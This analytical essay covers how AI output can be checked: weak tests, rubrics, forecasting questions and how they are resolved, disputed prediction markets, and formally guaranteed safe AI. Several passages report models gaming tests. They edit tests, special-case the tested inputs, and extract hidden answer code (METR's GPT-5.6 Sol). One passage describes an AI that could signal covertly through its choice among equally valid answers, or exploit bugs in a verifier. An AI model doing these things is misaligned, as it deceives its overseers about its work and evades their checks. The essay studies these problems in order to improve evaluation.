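With enough work, the tests for a fixed set of tasks could probably come close to specifying the correct behaviour, especially now that AI can do much of the searching. They still wouldn't measure how readable or maintainable the code is, because tests only check what a program does when it runs.

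### Passing the tests without doing the task

Weak tests become a bigger problem when someone uses them to choose among many attempts. Suppose each attempt at an issue has a probability c of being correct and a probability w of being wrong but passing anyway, and that every correct attempt passes. If someone keeps trying until an attempt passes, the probability that it is correct is

c / (c + w).

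If 2% of attempts pass the tests with a wrong patch (w) and 10% pass with a correct one (c), the accepted patch is correct 83% of the time. On a harder issue, where w is still 2% but c is only 0.5%, it is correct 20% of the time. Making more attempts raises the chance that one will pass, but it doesn't make the accepted patch more likely to be correct. Training a model on the same tests can increase w as well as c, because wrong and correct patches earn the same reward when they pass.

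*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models pass tests by violating the request. It altered existing benchmarks so that the tests contradicted the task. For example, a test might require a function that identifies prime numbers to report that 7 is not prime. The instructions told models to stop and explain the problem if the tests were wrong. No program that follows the request can pass these tests, so each pass means that the model violated the request, typically by editing the tests or by writing code that treats the tested case specially.

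GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value had been changed, but only 2.9% of similarly altered competition problems. On competition problems with contradictory tests, stricter instructions reduced its pass rate from 92% to 1%. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, letting it hand the problem to a person reduced its pass rate from 54% to 9%, but the same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated passes on the altered tasks, but the models then did worse on the unaltered ones.

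The exact SWE-bench percentages are less reliable than these contrasts. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reused the benchmark but excluded 120 of the 696 altered SWE-bench tasks because the alterations had broken the test files.

Measurements of 2026 models vary just as widely. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports a cheating rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, or 20.0% with a prompt that discouraged cheating. The older Claude Opus 4.6 had rates of 45.0% and 37.5%. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, and the seven agents it tested used them in 57% of runs. In November, *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reported that recent Claude models no longer had the problems that users had described earlier. It tested only one Claude model, Opus 4.8, on twenty tasks, so the problems may persist in other settings.

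Cheating can make a score almost meaningless. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate how long a software task the model could complete, measured by the time the task takes people. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

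### Rubrics

A rubric divides a judgment into separate questions and gives a rule for combining the answers. In its 2025 review, METR used a simple rubric under which a patch was acceptable only if it had none of five kinds of fault. Rubrics can cover qualities that tests miss, such as clear documentation, but someone usually still has to judge each item.

*sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of 60 programming tasks, combines tests with a rubric. An AI model, GPT-6 Sol, reads the agent's transcript, runs the code, and answers the rubric's questions, including whether the agent checked its own work and covered important edge cases. For 44 of the tasks, software also runs tests or style checks. GPT-6 Sol treats the results only as evidence, whereas in SWE-bench the same kind of test decides the score.

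The rule for combining the answers is the part a machine can apply exactly, but a person has to choose it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that, on a benchmark of legal work, Mythos 5 met 92.0% of the criteria on average but met every criterion in only 16.9% of tasks. These figures are compatible, since a model with a 92% chance of meeting each of 21 independent criteria would meet them all about 17% of the time. Whether the model did well depends on how much harm a single fault does in a legal document, which the list of criteria alone doesn't show.

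Splitting a judgment into separate questions makes disagreements easier to locate. Two reviewers who disagree about a patch may find that they differ only on its documentation. They can then write a more precise rule for documentation, or have a program check part of the question, such as whether any documentation exists. But to answer a question about "important edge cases," someone still has to decide which cases are important.

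A rubric can also miss problems that its writers did not anticipate. *UserSWE* (2026) uses a 13-item rubric to look for cheating and other problems in its test runs. After each batch of runs, the researchers read what the agents did and add rules for new kinds of failure, which takes about one person-day per batch.

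## Forecast questions with resolution criteria

People can check a forecast without reading the forecaster's reasoning. The forecaster gives a probability, and the event later happens or doesn't. This works only if the forecaster and the resolver, who settles the question, agree on what counts as the event. Written resolution criteria are meant to give them a shared definition.

### Rewriting a vague question

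Two people could observe the same ten years and still disagree on the answer to "Will AI disrupt white-collar work soon?" Five additions make the question possible to score, but each involves a tradeoff.

| Addition | Example | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | The number of people in the US with management, professional, sales or office jobs | Pay, the content of the jobs, other countries, and whether AI was the cause |
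| Threshold | A fall of at least 5% | The difference between a 4% fall and growth, or between a 5% fall and a 40% one |
| Date | From December 2026 to December 2028 | Any disruption that comes later, or that comes and goes in between |
| Source | The first figures that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes from its household survey | Whatever the survey misses, and any later corrections |
| Rule for missing data | If either December figure is still missing at the end of March 2029, compare the two Novembers; if that is impossible too, annul the question | The original dates, or any answer at all |

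The finished question is whether the Bureau's first figures will show at least 5% fewer people in these jobs in December 2028 than in December 2026.

The choice of quantity loses the most of the original question's meaning, because an ordinary recession could produce a Yes even if AI had nothing to do with it. Adding "because of AI" wouldn't help much, since the resolver would then have to decide why people had lost their jobs, which experts may well disagree about. It would be better to ask whether white-collar employment will fall by 5% relative to employment in other jobs. A general recession would then be less likely to produce a Yes, though one that mainly hit banks and offices still could.

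Employment is a measurable proxy for what the person asking cares about. Companies might cut office workers' pay instead of jobs, or keep their current staff and stop hiring graduates, in which case employment could take years to fall by 5%. Separate questions about pay and graduate hiring would catch some of this, but someone would still have to decide how much each answer matters. The losses from the threshold and the date are easier to reduce, since the person can ask the same question with 2% or 10%, or with 2030 as the end date.

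The Bureau can't publish a figure for December until the month is over, so the criteria need one date for the event and a later one for the evidence. Traders have fought over tens of millions of dollars because a question had only one date.

### The Brier score

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If p is the forecast probability of Yes, and o is 1 when the answer turns out to be Yes and 0 when it is No, the score is

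(p − o)².

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the answer is Yes and 0.64 if it is No. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all questions, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening. The table below shows what she can expect from reporting different probabilities.

| Reported probability | Score if Yes | Score if No | Expected score, given her belief |
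|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

She does best by reporting what she believes. This is true for any belief q, because the expected score from reporting p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Her report has no effect on the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when p equals q.

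Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty were simply the distance between p and o, her average penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so she would do better to exaggerate. The Brier score can also fail to encourage honesty if the rewards depend on something else. In a contest with a prize only for first place, a middling forecaster may have a better chance of winning with a few reckless forecasts than with honest ones.

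### Questions written and settled by AI

Every new question needs its own criteria, which take time to write. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents with web search to write the criteria and resolve the questions.

The agents started from 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, and proposed between one and seven rough questions for each. Other agents added precise criteria to all 14,073 questions. Further agents rated each question on quality, ambiguity and whether an AI agent could resolve it, and the researchers kept only questions with top marks on all three. After they removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, about 11% of the total. One was whether the US would report at least 2,000 measles cases in 2025. The agents needed web search because, without it, models had invented sources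 and written outdated questions, such as whether a space mission would fly by the end of 2025 when its launch had moved to 2026.

The remaining questions covered events up to the end of December 2025. In January 2026, three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer, and an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 decided the 131 questions where they disagreed. The system resolved 436 questions as Yes and 1,058 as No, and annulled 5.

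An expert forecaster then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, taking an average of 13 minutes each, and found that 4 had originally been resolved incorrectly. Bosse and colleagues estimate the error rate at 4.9%, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 9.8%. The estimate is above 4% because they assumed beforehand that every error rate was equally likely, which is equivalent to adding one error and one correct answer to the sample (5/102).

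In two of the four errors, the system answered Yes when the answer should have been No, or the reverse. In the other two, it answered a question that it should have annulled. The expert annulled three of the 100 questions, and the system annulled one of those three. The data was unavailable for all three, once because a US government shutdown had stopped its collection and twice because the permitted sources never published it.

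The system annulled far too few questions. It annulled five of the 1,499, all on the advice of Opus, whereas Bosse and colleagues estimate from the expert's three annulments that 3.9%, or about 58, needed annulling. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none, because they tended to rely on snippets in search results without checking that the criteria allowed the source. One question asked whether the US Department of Transportation would list any new road safety grants on certain web pages before the end of the year. Gemini looked at the current page, found that its last update fell within the right period, and gave an answer. Opus, depending on the prompt, either concluded that it couldn't verify the answer or found archived copies of the pages from the right dates.

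A No can also be hard to establish. The Gemini agents wrongly resolved a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. They found no reports of the additions and took that as evidence that they hadn't happened, but the answer was in a database the agents had trouble searching.

On Metaculus, a leading forecasting platform where people write the questions, about 8% of questions have been annulled. Bosse and colleagues say their rate of 3.9% compares favourably with this. The result is encouraging, but the interval around their estimate runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes the Metaculus rate. Their questions also had to last only about three months, which gives a source less time to disappear. Outside experts who read 149 of the questions rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Annulments undercount bad wording, because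 an ambiguous question can still be resolved if the ambiguous case never arises.

### How resolution errors change the best forecast

Strictly speaking, the Brier score rewards an honest probability of the resolver's verdict, which may differ from the probability of the event. Suppose the resolver flips a share e of the answers at random. Someone who believes that an event has probability q should then expect a verdict of Yes with probability

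q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e.

If q is 95% and e is 4.9%, this is 0.95 × 0.951 + 0.05 × 0.049, or about 90.6%. The forecaster would score best by reporting 90.6%, even though her own estimate is 95%. Reporting 95% would worsen her score by only about 0.002 per question on average.

The 4.9% is too high for this purpose because it includes the missed annulments. If the resolver flips 2% of answers, as it did in the sample of 100, the best report is 93.2%. Missed annulments do a different kind of harm, because forecasters are scored on questions that have no valid answer.

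Resolution errors matter more as forecasters improve. A perfect forecaster who always reported 0% or 100% should score 0, but would score 0.049 if the resolver flipped 4.9% of the answers. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.134. GPT-5 scored 0.149 and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179, while giving every question the overall Yes rate of 29% would have scored about 0.207. Better forecasting therefore did improve scores on these questions. However, Gemini 3 Pro also resolved most of them, and if it misread a question the same way when forecasting and when resolving, the mistake would have helped its score.

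Real errors are also systematic. A resolver that overlooks obscure events, for example, will resolve too many questions as No. A forecaster who noticed this could improve her score by giving lower probabilities to obscure events, including those she expected to happen.

### Three disputed markets

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 30 cents suggests that traders put the chance at roughly 30%. The resolver decides who gets paid, so any gap in the resolution criteria can be worth a lot of money to some traders.

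Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, is a company known for holding bitcoin. The platform Polymarket had a market on whether it would sell any by May 31, 2026. On June 1, Strategy disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoins between May 26 and May 31. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) describes the argument over whether the sale also had to be public by the deadline. Polymarket posted a bulletin telling voters that confirmation after the deadline "does not qualify", and the market resolved No. Versions of the market with later deadlines had already resolved Yes without dispute.

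Two traders sued Polymarket in July. According to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), they argue that the rules required only a sale by May 31 and named Strategy as the main source of information, and that Polymarket added the requirement for confirmation afterwards. If the complaint describes the rules correctly, the traders have the better reading, because selling something and announcing the sale are different events. Without some deadline for evidence, Polymarket could never safely settle a market as No, since a sale might be discovered years later. But it could have set that deadline before trading began, with a clause such as "according to information published by June 15".

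A more detailed definition doesn't always prevent a dispute. In February 2026, the rapper Cardi B appeared briefly in the Super Bowl halftime show, dancing and mouthing lyrics without a microphone. Traders had bet on whether she would "perform". The law firm Steptoe, citing the Associated Press, reports more than $47.3 million in trading on Kalshi, whose market covered several possible performers, and over $10 million on Polymarket. Polymarket counted her appearance as a performance and paid the Yes side.

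Kalshi's rules said that dancing or appearing on stage without singing or playing an instrument was not a performance. That seems to cover the case, but Kalshi decided it was unclear whether she had sung. It invoked a clause giving it discretion over ambiguities and settled at the last traded price, 26 cents for each Yes contract and 74 cents for each No. One trader who had backed Yes complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator, and asked for about $3,700.

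Paying out at the last price may have been a fair compromise, but it gives no evidence of whether the traders were right, because it compares their forecast with itself. Under Polymarket's resolution of Yes, a forecast of 26% would have had a Brier score of about 0.55. Two markets with nearly the same title can have different resolution criteria, so comparing their prices is risky for anyone who hasn't read both sets of rules.

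The dispute over Iran involved both a definition and a date. Polymarket had a market on whether the US and Iran would agree to a "permanent peace deal" by June 15, 2026. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) reports that a deal had to indicate explicitly that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease. Just before the deadline, the two countries announced a memorandum of understanding. Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* reports that the memorandum declared a "permanent end of military operations" but also committed them to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days. The rules excluded temporary agreements and required either an official signing or clear announcements from both governments that they had signed. The official signing came on June 17, after the deadline.

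Each side could therefore point to words that supported it. The market resolved Yes. Al Bawaba's *'The US will invade Iran before 2027'* (2026) reports that in August Trump gave Iran a "last chance" to sign a deal. This makes the verdict look absurd, but it doesn't prove that the resolver misapplied the criteria, which were about what an agreement said, not whether the peace would last. A trader who wanted to bet on peace needed a different question, such as whether either country would attack the other in the following twelve months.

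### Who decides

Kalshi settles disputes itself, under rules it files with the CFTC. Its traders bet against each other, so it has no direct stake in which side wins, but traders have to accept its discretion.

Polymarket leaves disputes on its main international platform to an outside system called UMA. When a market closes, someone proposes an outcome, which stands unless someone else challenges it. If someone challenges a second proposal too, holders of UMA's tokens vote, and each vote is weighted by the number of tokens behind it. Voters on the winning side receive some of the tokens the losing side staked.

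This reward is meant to encourage voters to tell the truth, but they earn it by agreeing with the majority. A small holder who expects the large holders to read the criteria differently has a financial reason to vote with them.

Voters can also have money on the outcome. Osipovich and Kessler (2026), in *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*, an investigation for The Wall Street Journal, report that nothing stops token holders from voting on their own bets. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, gives the Journal's main figures:

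- The Journal could link at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts.
- In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had a direct stake in the result.
- In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.

The one-in-five figure is better evidence of a conflict of interest than the 60%, because a voter can have a Polymarket account without having a stake in the disputed market. But even the one-in-five figure doesn't show how often voters with a conflict changed the result. One voter, known as Scout, told the Journal that he regularly voted on markets he had bet on, and said the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". People with money at stake do have a reason to read the rules closely, but they also have a reason to misread them.

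In the Iran vote, a trader who had lost money on the market calculated that the seven largest of 565 voters held 50.3% of the voting power and all chose Yes. Ynetnews concludes that seven people effectively decided the result. But The Block reported during the vote that more than 99% of the voting power had gone to Yes. If the final split was similar, Yes would have won without those seven. The smaller voters may still have been following them, but we can't tell from the totals.

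A 2025 market on whether Ukraine would sign a mineral deal with Trump is a more troubling case. Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* reports that the market resolved Yes although no agreement existed, and that a single wallet had cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket refused refunds, and UMA later restricted who could propose an outcome.

Only a small share of Polymarket's markets are disputed. Polymarket told the Journal that 0.2% of its contracts lead to a UMA vote, according to Webull. Osipovich and Kessler counted more than 1,150 disputed markets in 2026 by mid-May, already more than in all of 2025, according to Chepkova. The two figures are compatible because Polymarket runs so many markets. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) counts 435,672 that settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026.

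But 0.2% is a poor guide to the risk in a question about politics or war, because many markets are on things like the price of bitcoin five minutes from now, where there is little to interpret. Disputed markets can also be much larger than average. ACDC's totals imply an average of about $125,000 in bets per market, while Ynetnews puts the June 15 Iran market at $177 million.

Settling every market from a data feed would remove the need for votes, but it would limit the questions people could ask, and traders can sometimes influence the data. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) describes a working paper on about 16,000 of Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contracts, which settle automatically from a price feed. The researchers found repeated bursts of buying or selling on the exchange Binance in the last seconds before settlement.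 The feed reported the price correctly, but some traders had apparently pushed the price in their favor. The researchers estimate that this moved about $1.28 million from ordinary traders to more sophisticated ones over two months.

### Judging the forecaster

Even when a question is resolved correctly, the outcome is weak evidence of the judgment behind a single forecast. If someone gives an event a 90% chance and it doesn't happen, the estimate may have been wrong, or it may have been right and this was the one case in ten. Bosse and colleagues point out that it takes many questions to distinguish a good forecast of 70% from a poor one of 60%.

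A short calculation shows how many. Suppose the true chance is 70% on every question, and that one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The second forecaster's Brier score is worse by 0.07 when the answer is Yes and better by 0.13 when it is No. On average she is worse by only 0.01 per question, but the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.092. The better forecaster has a 95% chance of being ahead after n questions when

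0.01 × √n / 0.092 ≈ 1.64,

which gives an n of about 230.

That assumes the questions are independent. In the set that Bosse and colleagues used, 121 questions were about diplomacy over the war in Gaza, and one surprise there could have changed many answers at once. A forecaster can also do well with a few simple rules of thumb. For example, questions about whether a large institution would do something within three months of announcing it almost always resolved No, so assuming that institutions are slow would have worked well on those.

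A forecaster can also score well with bad reasoning. Someone who expected AI to replace office workers would get full credit on the employment question even if a recession caused the fall. Further questions about the cause would help, such as whether the occupations that use AI most lost the most jobs.

**Distant questions.** A forecast about 2040 can't help anyone decide whom to trust in 2027. Forecasters can instead look for a related indicator that will resolve sooner. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance that AI will have halved white-collar employment by 2040, and a 25% chance that job advertisements for new graduates will fall by a third by the end of 2028. If the advertisements do fall that much, she will raise her forecast for 2040 to 60%, and if they don't, she will lower it to 20%. Her numbers are consistent, because 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%.

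At the end of 2028, she will find out whether the advertisements fell, which will weakly test her 25% estimate. Her 60% and 20% estimates, which express how much the indicator has to do with the distant event, can't be tested until 2040. Nearer indicators therefore give early evidence of whether someone is good at forecasting indicators, but concluding that the same person is also good at forecasting distant events requires a further assumption.

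Some evidence suggests that breaking a question into smaller ones improves short-term forecasts. For 500 of their questions, Bosse and colleagues had an agent write three to five subquestions, then gave Gemini 3 Pro the research and forecasts for these before it answered the main question. Its average Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The improvement is small and may be partly due to chance. The research for the subquestions was also done two days later, so it may have included some fresh news. All of the main questions closed within about ten weeks, so the experiment doesn't show whether subquestions help with forecasts that run for decades.

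People often want forecasts to help them choose between options. A conditional question asks what will happen if some condition is met, such as someone choosing a particular option. If the condition isn't met, the resolver annuls the question. One of the 1,499 questions asked whether at least three states would pay to keep national parks open if the federal government shut down.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to give its staff an AI assistant. It asks forecasters how likely output per person is to rise by 10% within a year, and they say 60% if it introduces the assistant and 40% if it doesn't. The company introduces it, and output rises by 12%. The resolver settles the first question as Yes and annuls the second. The company still doesn't know whether output would have risen anyway, so the 20-point difference it based its decision on remains untested.

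The difference may reflect when the company buys tools rather than what the assistant does. If the company tends to buy new tools when business is already growing, the purchase is a sign of growth, and forecasters could correctly give a higher probability for the case with the assistant even if they thought the assistant was useless.

A company with 200 branches could solve both problems by choosing 100 of them at random to get the assistant. The resolver could then settle questions about both groups, and because the choice was random, no one could infer from it which branches were already growing. But many important decisions, such as whether to sign a peace agreement, come up only once and are too serious to make at random. Forecasters can still answer a question about each option, but the resolver will have to annul the question about the option not chosen.

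## Judgments that resist formal statement

A forecast about the option not chosen is hard to check because nobody will ever see the outcome. Other tasks are hard to check for other reasons, and formalization helps with some far more than others. The table lists nine.

| Why checking is hard | Example | What formalization does |
|---|---|---|
| The result is very long | The 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Removes the difficulty, because the kernel goes through every line |
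| There are too many cases to try | Whether a compression program can restore every file | Removes it with a proof, or reduces it with a property-based test |
| Only specialists can follow the work | A new theorem in algebra | Reduces it, because specialists need to read only the statement and definitions |
| The answer arrives late | Whether office employment will fall by 5% in two years | Leaves the wait, though people can agree in advance on what to look for |
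| Nobody will observe the answer | How a company would have done without its new software | Leaves it, unless someone can run an experiment |
| The test would be dangerous | Whether an AI would seize power if it had the chance | Leaves it, though proofs about other software can limit what the AI can reach |
| The standard is in one person's head | Which flat a family would be happiest in | Reduces it, because the family can react to examples |
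| The answer depends on weighing a lot of evidence together | Whether a new AI is safe to release | Reduces it a little, because a program can check the arithmetic but not the weights |
| There is no agreed standard | Whether a poem is beautiful | Leaves it |

Length and the number of cases mostly add to the effort of checking. A large enough team could have read the whole Fermat proof, and Lean greatly reduced the effort required. More effort doesn't settle whether the poem is good. A machine could check the average of a hundred critics' ratings, but that average would show only what those critics thought. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026), an essay on how to tell whether a language model's answer is correct, excludes artistic tasks because judgments of them depend largely on social norms and personal feeling.

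Real work often combines several of these difficulties. A report on a company's finances may contain sums that a program can check, predictions that take a year to test, and advice whose value depends on what the owners want. Software maintainers also reject some patches for being badly written even though they pass every test. A prediction that takes a year to test fails Wei's condition on speed, and a poem fails the one on objective truth.

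A task can also look uncheckable only because nobody has done it well yet. The post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes how 12 models, released over three years, tried to reproduce the same piece of alignment research. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that a check would have had nothing to grade. Anyone who had seen only those attempts might have wrongly classified the task as uncheckable.

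### Words without a fixed boundary

A single word can make a task hard to formalize. A program can easily apply a tax rule that requires people to pay 20% of any income above £10,000. But suppose an employment rule requires employers to make "reasonable" changes so that disabled staff can do their jobs. Buying a £200 desk is clearly reasonable for a large bank, and rebuilding its headquarters is clearly not. Whether a £6,000 lift is reasonable for a bookshop with four staff depends on the shop's finances, its lease and the other ways of solving the problem.

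Philosophers say that words like "reasonable" have open texture, meaning that a new case can always arise that their definitions don't settle. Friedrich Waismann introduced the term in the 1940s, and H. L. A. Hart applied it to law. Hart's example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles or toy cars. Open texture is more than ordinary vagueness, because even if judges had settled every case so far, the next one could raise something nobody had considered.

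Lawmakers could replace "reasonable" with "costing no more than 1% of annual turnover". A program could check that, but it would be a different rule. A bookshop with a turnover of £300,000 would never have to spend more than £3,000, even if its owner could easily afford the lift. Lawmakers do sometimes accept a crude substitute, such as a speed limit in place of "drive at a reasonable speed", but traffic law usually keeps a separate offence of careless driving for cases the limit doesn't cover.

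Tax law also has terms that require judgment. Before a program can calculate the tax, someone may have to decide whether a laptop used for both work and games is a business expense. Formalization still helps by separating this decision, which an inspector makes, from the arithmetic, which the program does. Similarly, an employment tribunal could decide what was reasonable and let a program calculate the compensation.

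### Guaranteed safe AI

"Harm" and "safe" have open texture too, which matters for anyone who wants to prove that an AI system is safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of powerful AI should have to give a quantitative guarantee of its safety, much as aircraft and nuclear power plants have to meet strict standards. They doubt that testing alone can provide that guarantee. Users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation.

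Testing also takes a very long time to rule out rare failures. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing help, it probably fails less than once per million miles. This is a little generous, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of passing the test. By the same arithmetic as for property-based tests, a million clean miles rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about three per million. This bound also assumes that conditions stay the same, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars.

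Their alternative has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces evidence, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The evidence may be a proof that covers every input or an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification.

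A much simplified power grid shows how the parts fit together. Let x be the gap between the grid's frequency and its target. In the world model, an AI controller halves the gap every second, but changes in demand can add up to d in either direction. The gap one second later, x′, therefore satisfies

|x′| ≤ |x|/2 + d.

The safety specification requires the gap never to exceed 2d. If the gap is at most 2d now, then one second later it is at most 2d/2 + d = 2d. By induction, a gap that starts within the limit always stays within it. A proof for a real grid would be much harder to find, but an AI could search for it and a small program could check it.

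The proof depends on d, the largest change in demand. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to err on the side of caution where possible, so an engineer might set d at twice the largest change on record. A broken cable could still cause a change larger than d. Nobody can prove that this won't happen, because it depends on cables and weather.

A small doubt about the world model can outweigh a very strong proof. Suppose a proof puts the chance of disaster at one in a million if the world model is accurate, and there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. In that case the proof sets no limit at all, so the overall chance of disaster could be as high as

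0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 1%.

Reducing the proof's chance of error to one in a billion would hardly change this; that would take better evidence about the world. Fetzer made the same objection about programs running on physical computers, and it is stronger here because an AI that acts in the world depends on much more than a processor.

Dalrymple and colleagues could answer that engineers have always relied on imperfect models. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for power grids, where engineers know the main forces and can add a safety margin, but a weak one for an AI that advises millions of people, since nobody has equations for what people will do with the advice.

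The safety specification is just as hard to write. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalize in general, though researchers have proposed definitions of both. They suggest using narrower definitions for particular settings, or several specifications at once. One option is to limit how much the AI raises the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. But an AI that always does nothing would pass automatically, even if it detected a gas leak and warned nobody. Comparing the AI with a competent human operator instead would solve that problem, but it would require a definition of "competent".

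Someone also has to choose the acceptable level of risk. Dalrymple and colleagues say that society should ideally decide this through collective deliberation. A verifier can confirm that a risk is below one in 100,000, but whether people should accept that risk is a political question.

### What became of the programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funder. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

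In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that new AI models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations. The programme had planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI for this work, but he now expected general models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the team into tools for modelling and verification.

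Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out a revised plan in May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight cybersecurity projects, whose goals range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. As a precedent, Ammann cites an earlier US defence programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard.

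ARIA's change of plan moves the programme towards problems where specifications are easier to write. It doesn't show that guarantees for AI are impossible, because ARIA's stated reasons concern the speed of AI progress and the prospects for international agreement.

Dalrymple still supports the engineering. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 podcast interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he compares unsafe AI to uranium, which is dangerous but useful inside a containment vessel. The aim is to make use of an AI that may remain untrustworthy by keeping it in a sealed environment, having it produce software with a proof, and releasing only the software.

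Even then, if a specification allows several answers, the AI could send a message through the one it picks. If 1,024 delivery schedules are equally good, picking one can convey 10 bits. The podcast's summary describes fixing this by adding tiebreaking rules, perhaps fifty, until only one answer is correct. It also cites Dalrymple's estimate that tasks worth 5% to 12% of GDP could eventually work this way. That would be an enormous amount of work, but by the same estimate at least 88% of the economy would need something else.

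### Proofs about software

*The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, an online post, promotes a similarly narrow aim. It uses "scalable formal oversight" for any method that uses formal checks to confine AI or audit its work, especially when the work is software. This doesn't require formalizing human values or proving anything about the AI's motives. If an agent has to prove that its code never opens a network connection, a valid proof is equally good whether or not the agent is trustworthy.

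The post lists several flaws in the approach. Code can meet its specification and still be dangerous in a way the specification doesn't cover, for example by producing output that manipulates the people who read it. The AI might also find a bug in the verifier. And people want safety guarantees for many tasks that don't involve code. The post mentions the French legal code as one place where formal methods might still help, which fits the earlier contrast between calculating a tax and judging what is reasonable.

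According to the post, better tools for writing specifications are the missing piece, and the whole programme may be unworkable without them. A commenter replied that better tools would only move the difficulty. Formalization splits the question of whether something is true of the world into two: whether it follows from the specification, and whether the specification captures the world. A machine can check the first, but nobody can settle the second from inside the formal system. The post's author agreed.

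In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) thinks the work left to people is manageable. Miranda's colleagues had worried that AI produces text faster than anyone can read it, so researchers end up skimming and trusting it. Miranda answers that if the AI writes its argument in Lean, people need to understand only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. They must read those carefully, because Miranda considers a valid proof of the wrong statement worse than no proof.

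This describes the Riemann hypothesis well, but not the classification of finite simple groups, with its thousands of lines of definitions. Assumptions about the physical world are even harder to judge. A mathematician can judge a definition by thinking about it, but judging whether d is large enough for the power grid takes records of demand and some idea of what could go wrong. Ammann also expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, and wants tools that show reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions.

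Miranda suggests that a rich enough formal language could express most of what people care about, even love. Perhaps it could, but people might not accept the resulting definitions. Two people could give precise, incompatible definitions of love, and both would type-check in Lean. Miranda does say that people may never be able to delegate knowing what they want.

### Systems without a specification

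Miranda's argument assumes that there is a statement to review. Galois, a company that has spent years formalizing systems for clients, argues in *Specifications Don't Exist* that for most software there isn't one. The article distinguishes difficult work from work that is "merely expensive". Verifying GCC, a large and widely used compiler, would be merely expensive. Galois guesses, half in jest, that it would cost less than $2.4 billion. Verifying a web browser is difficult because nobody can say precisely what a browser is supposed to do.

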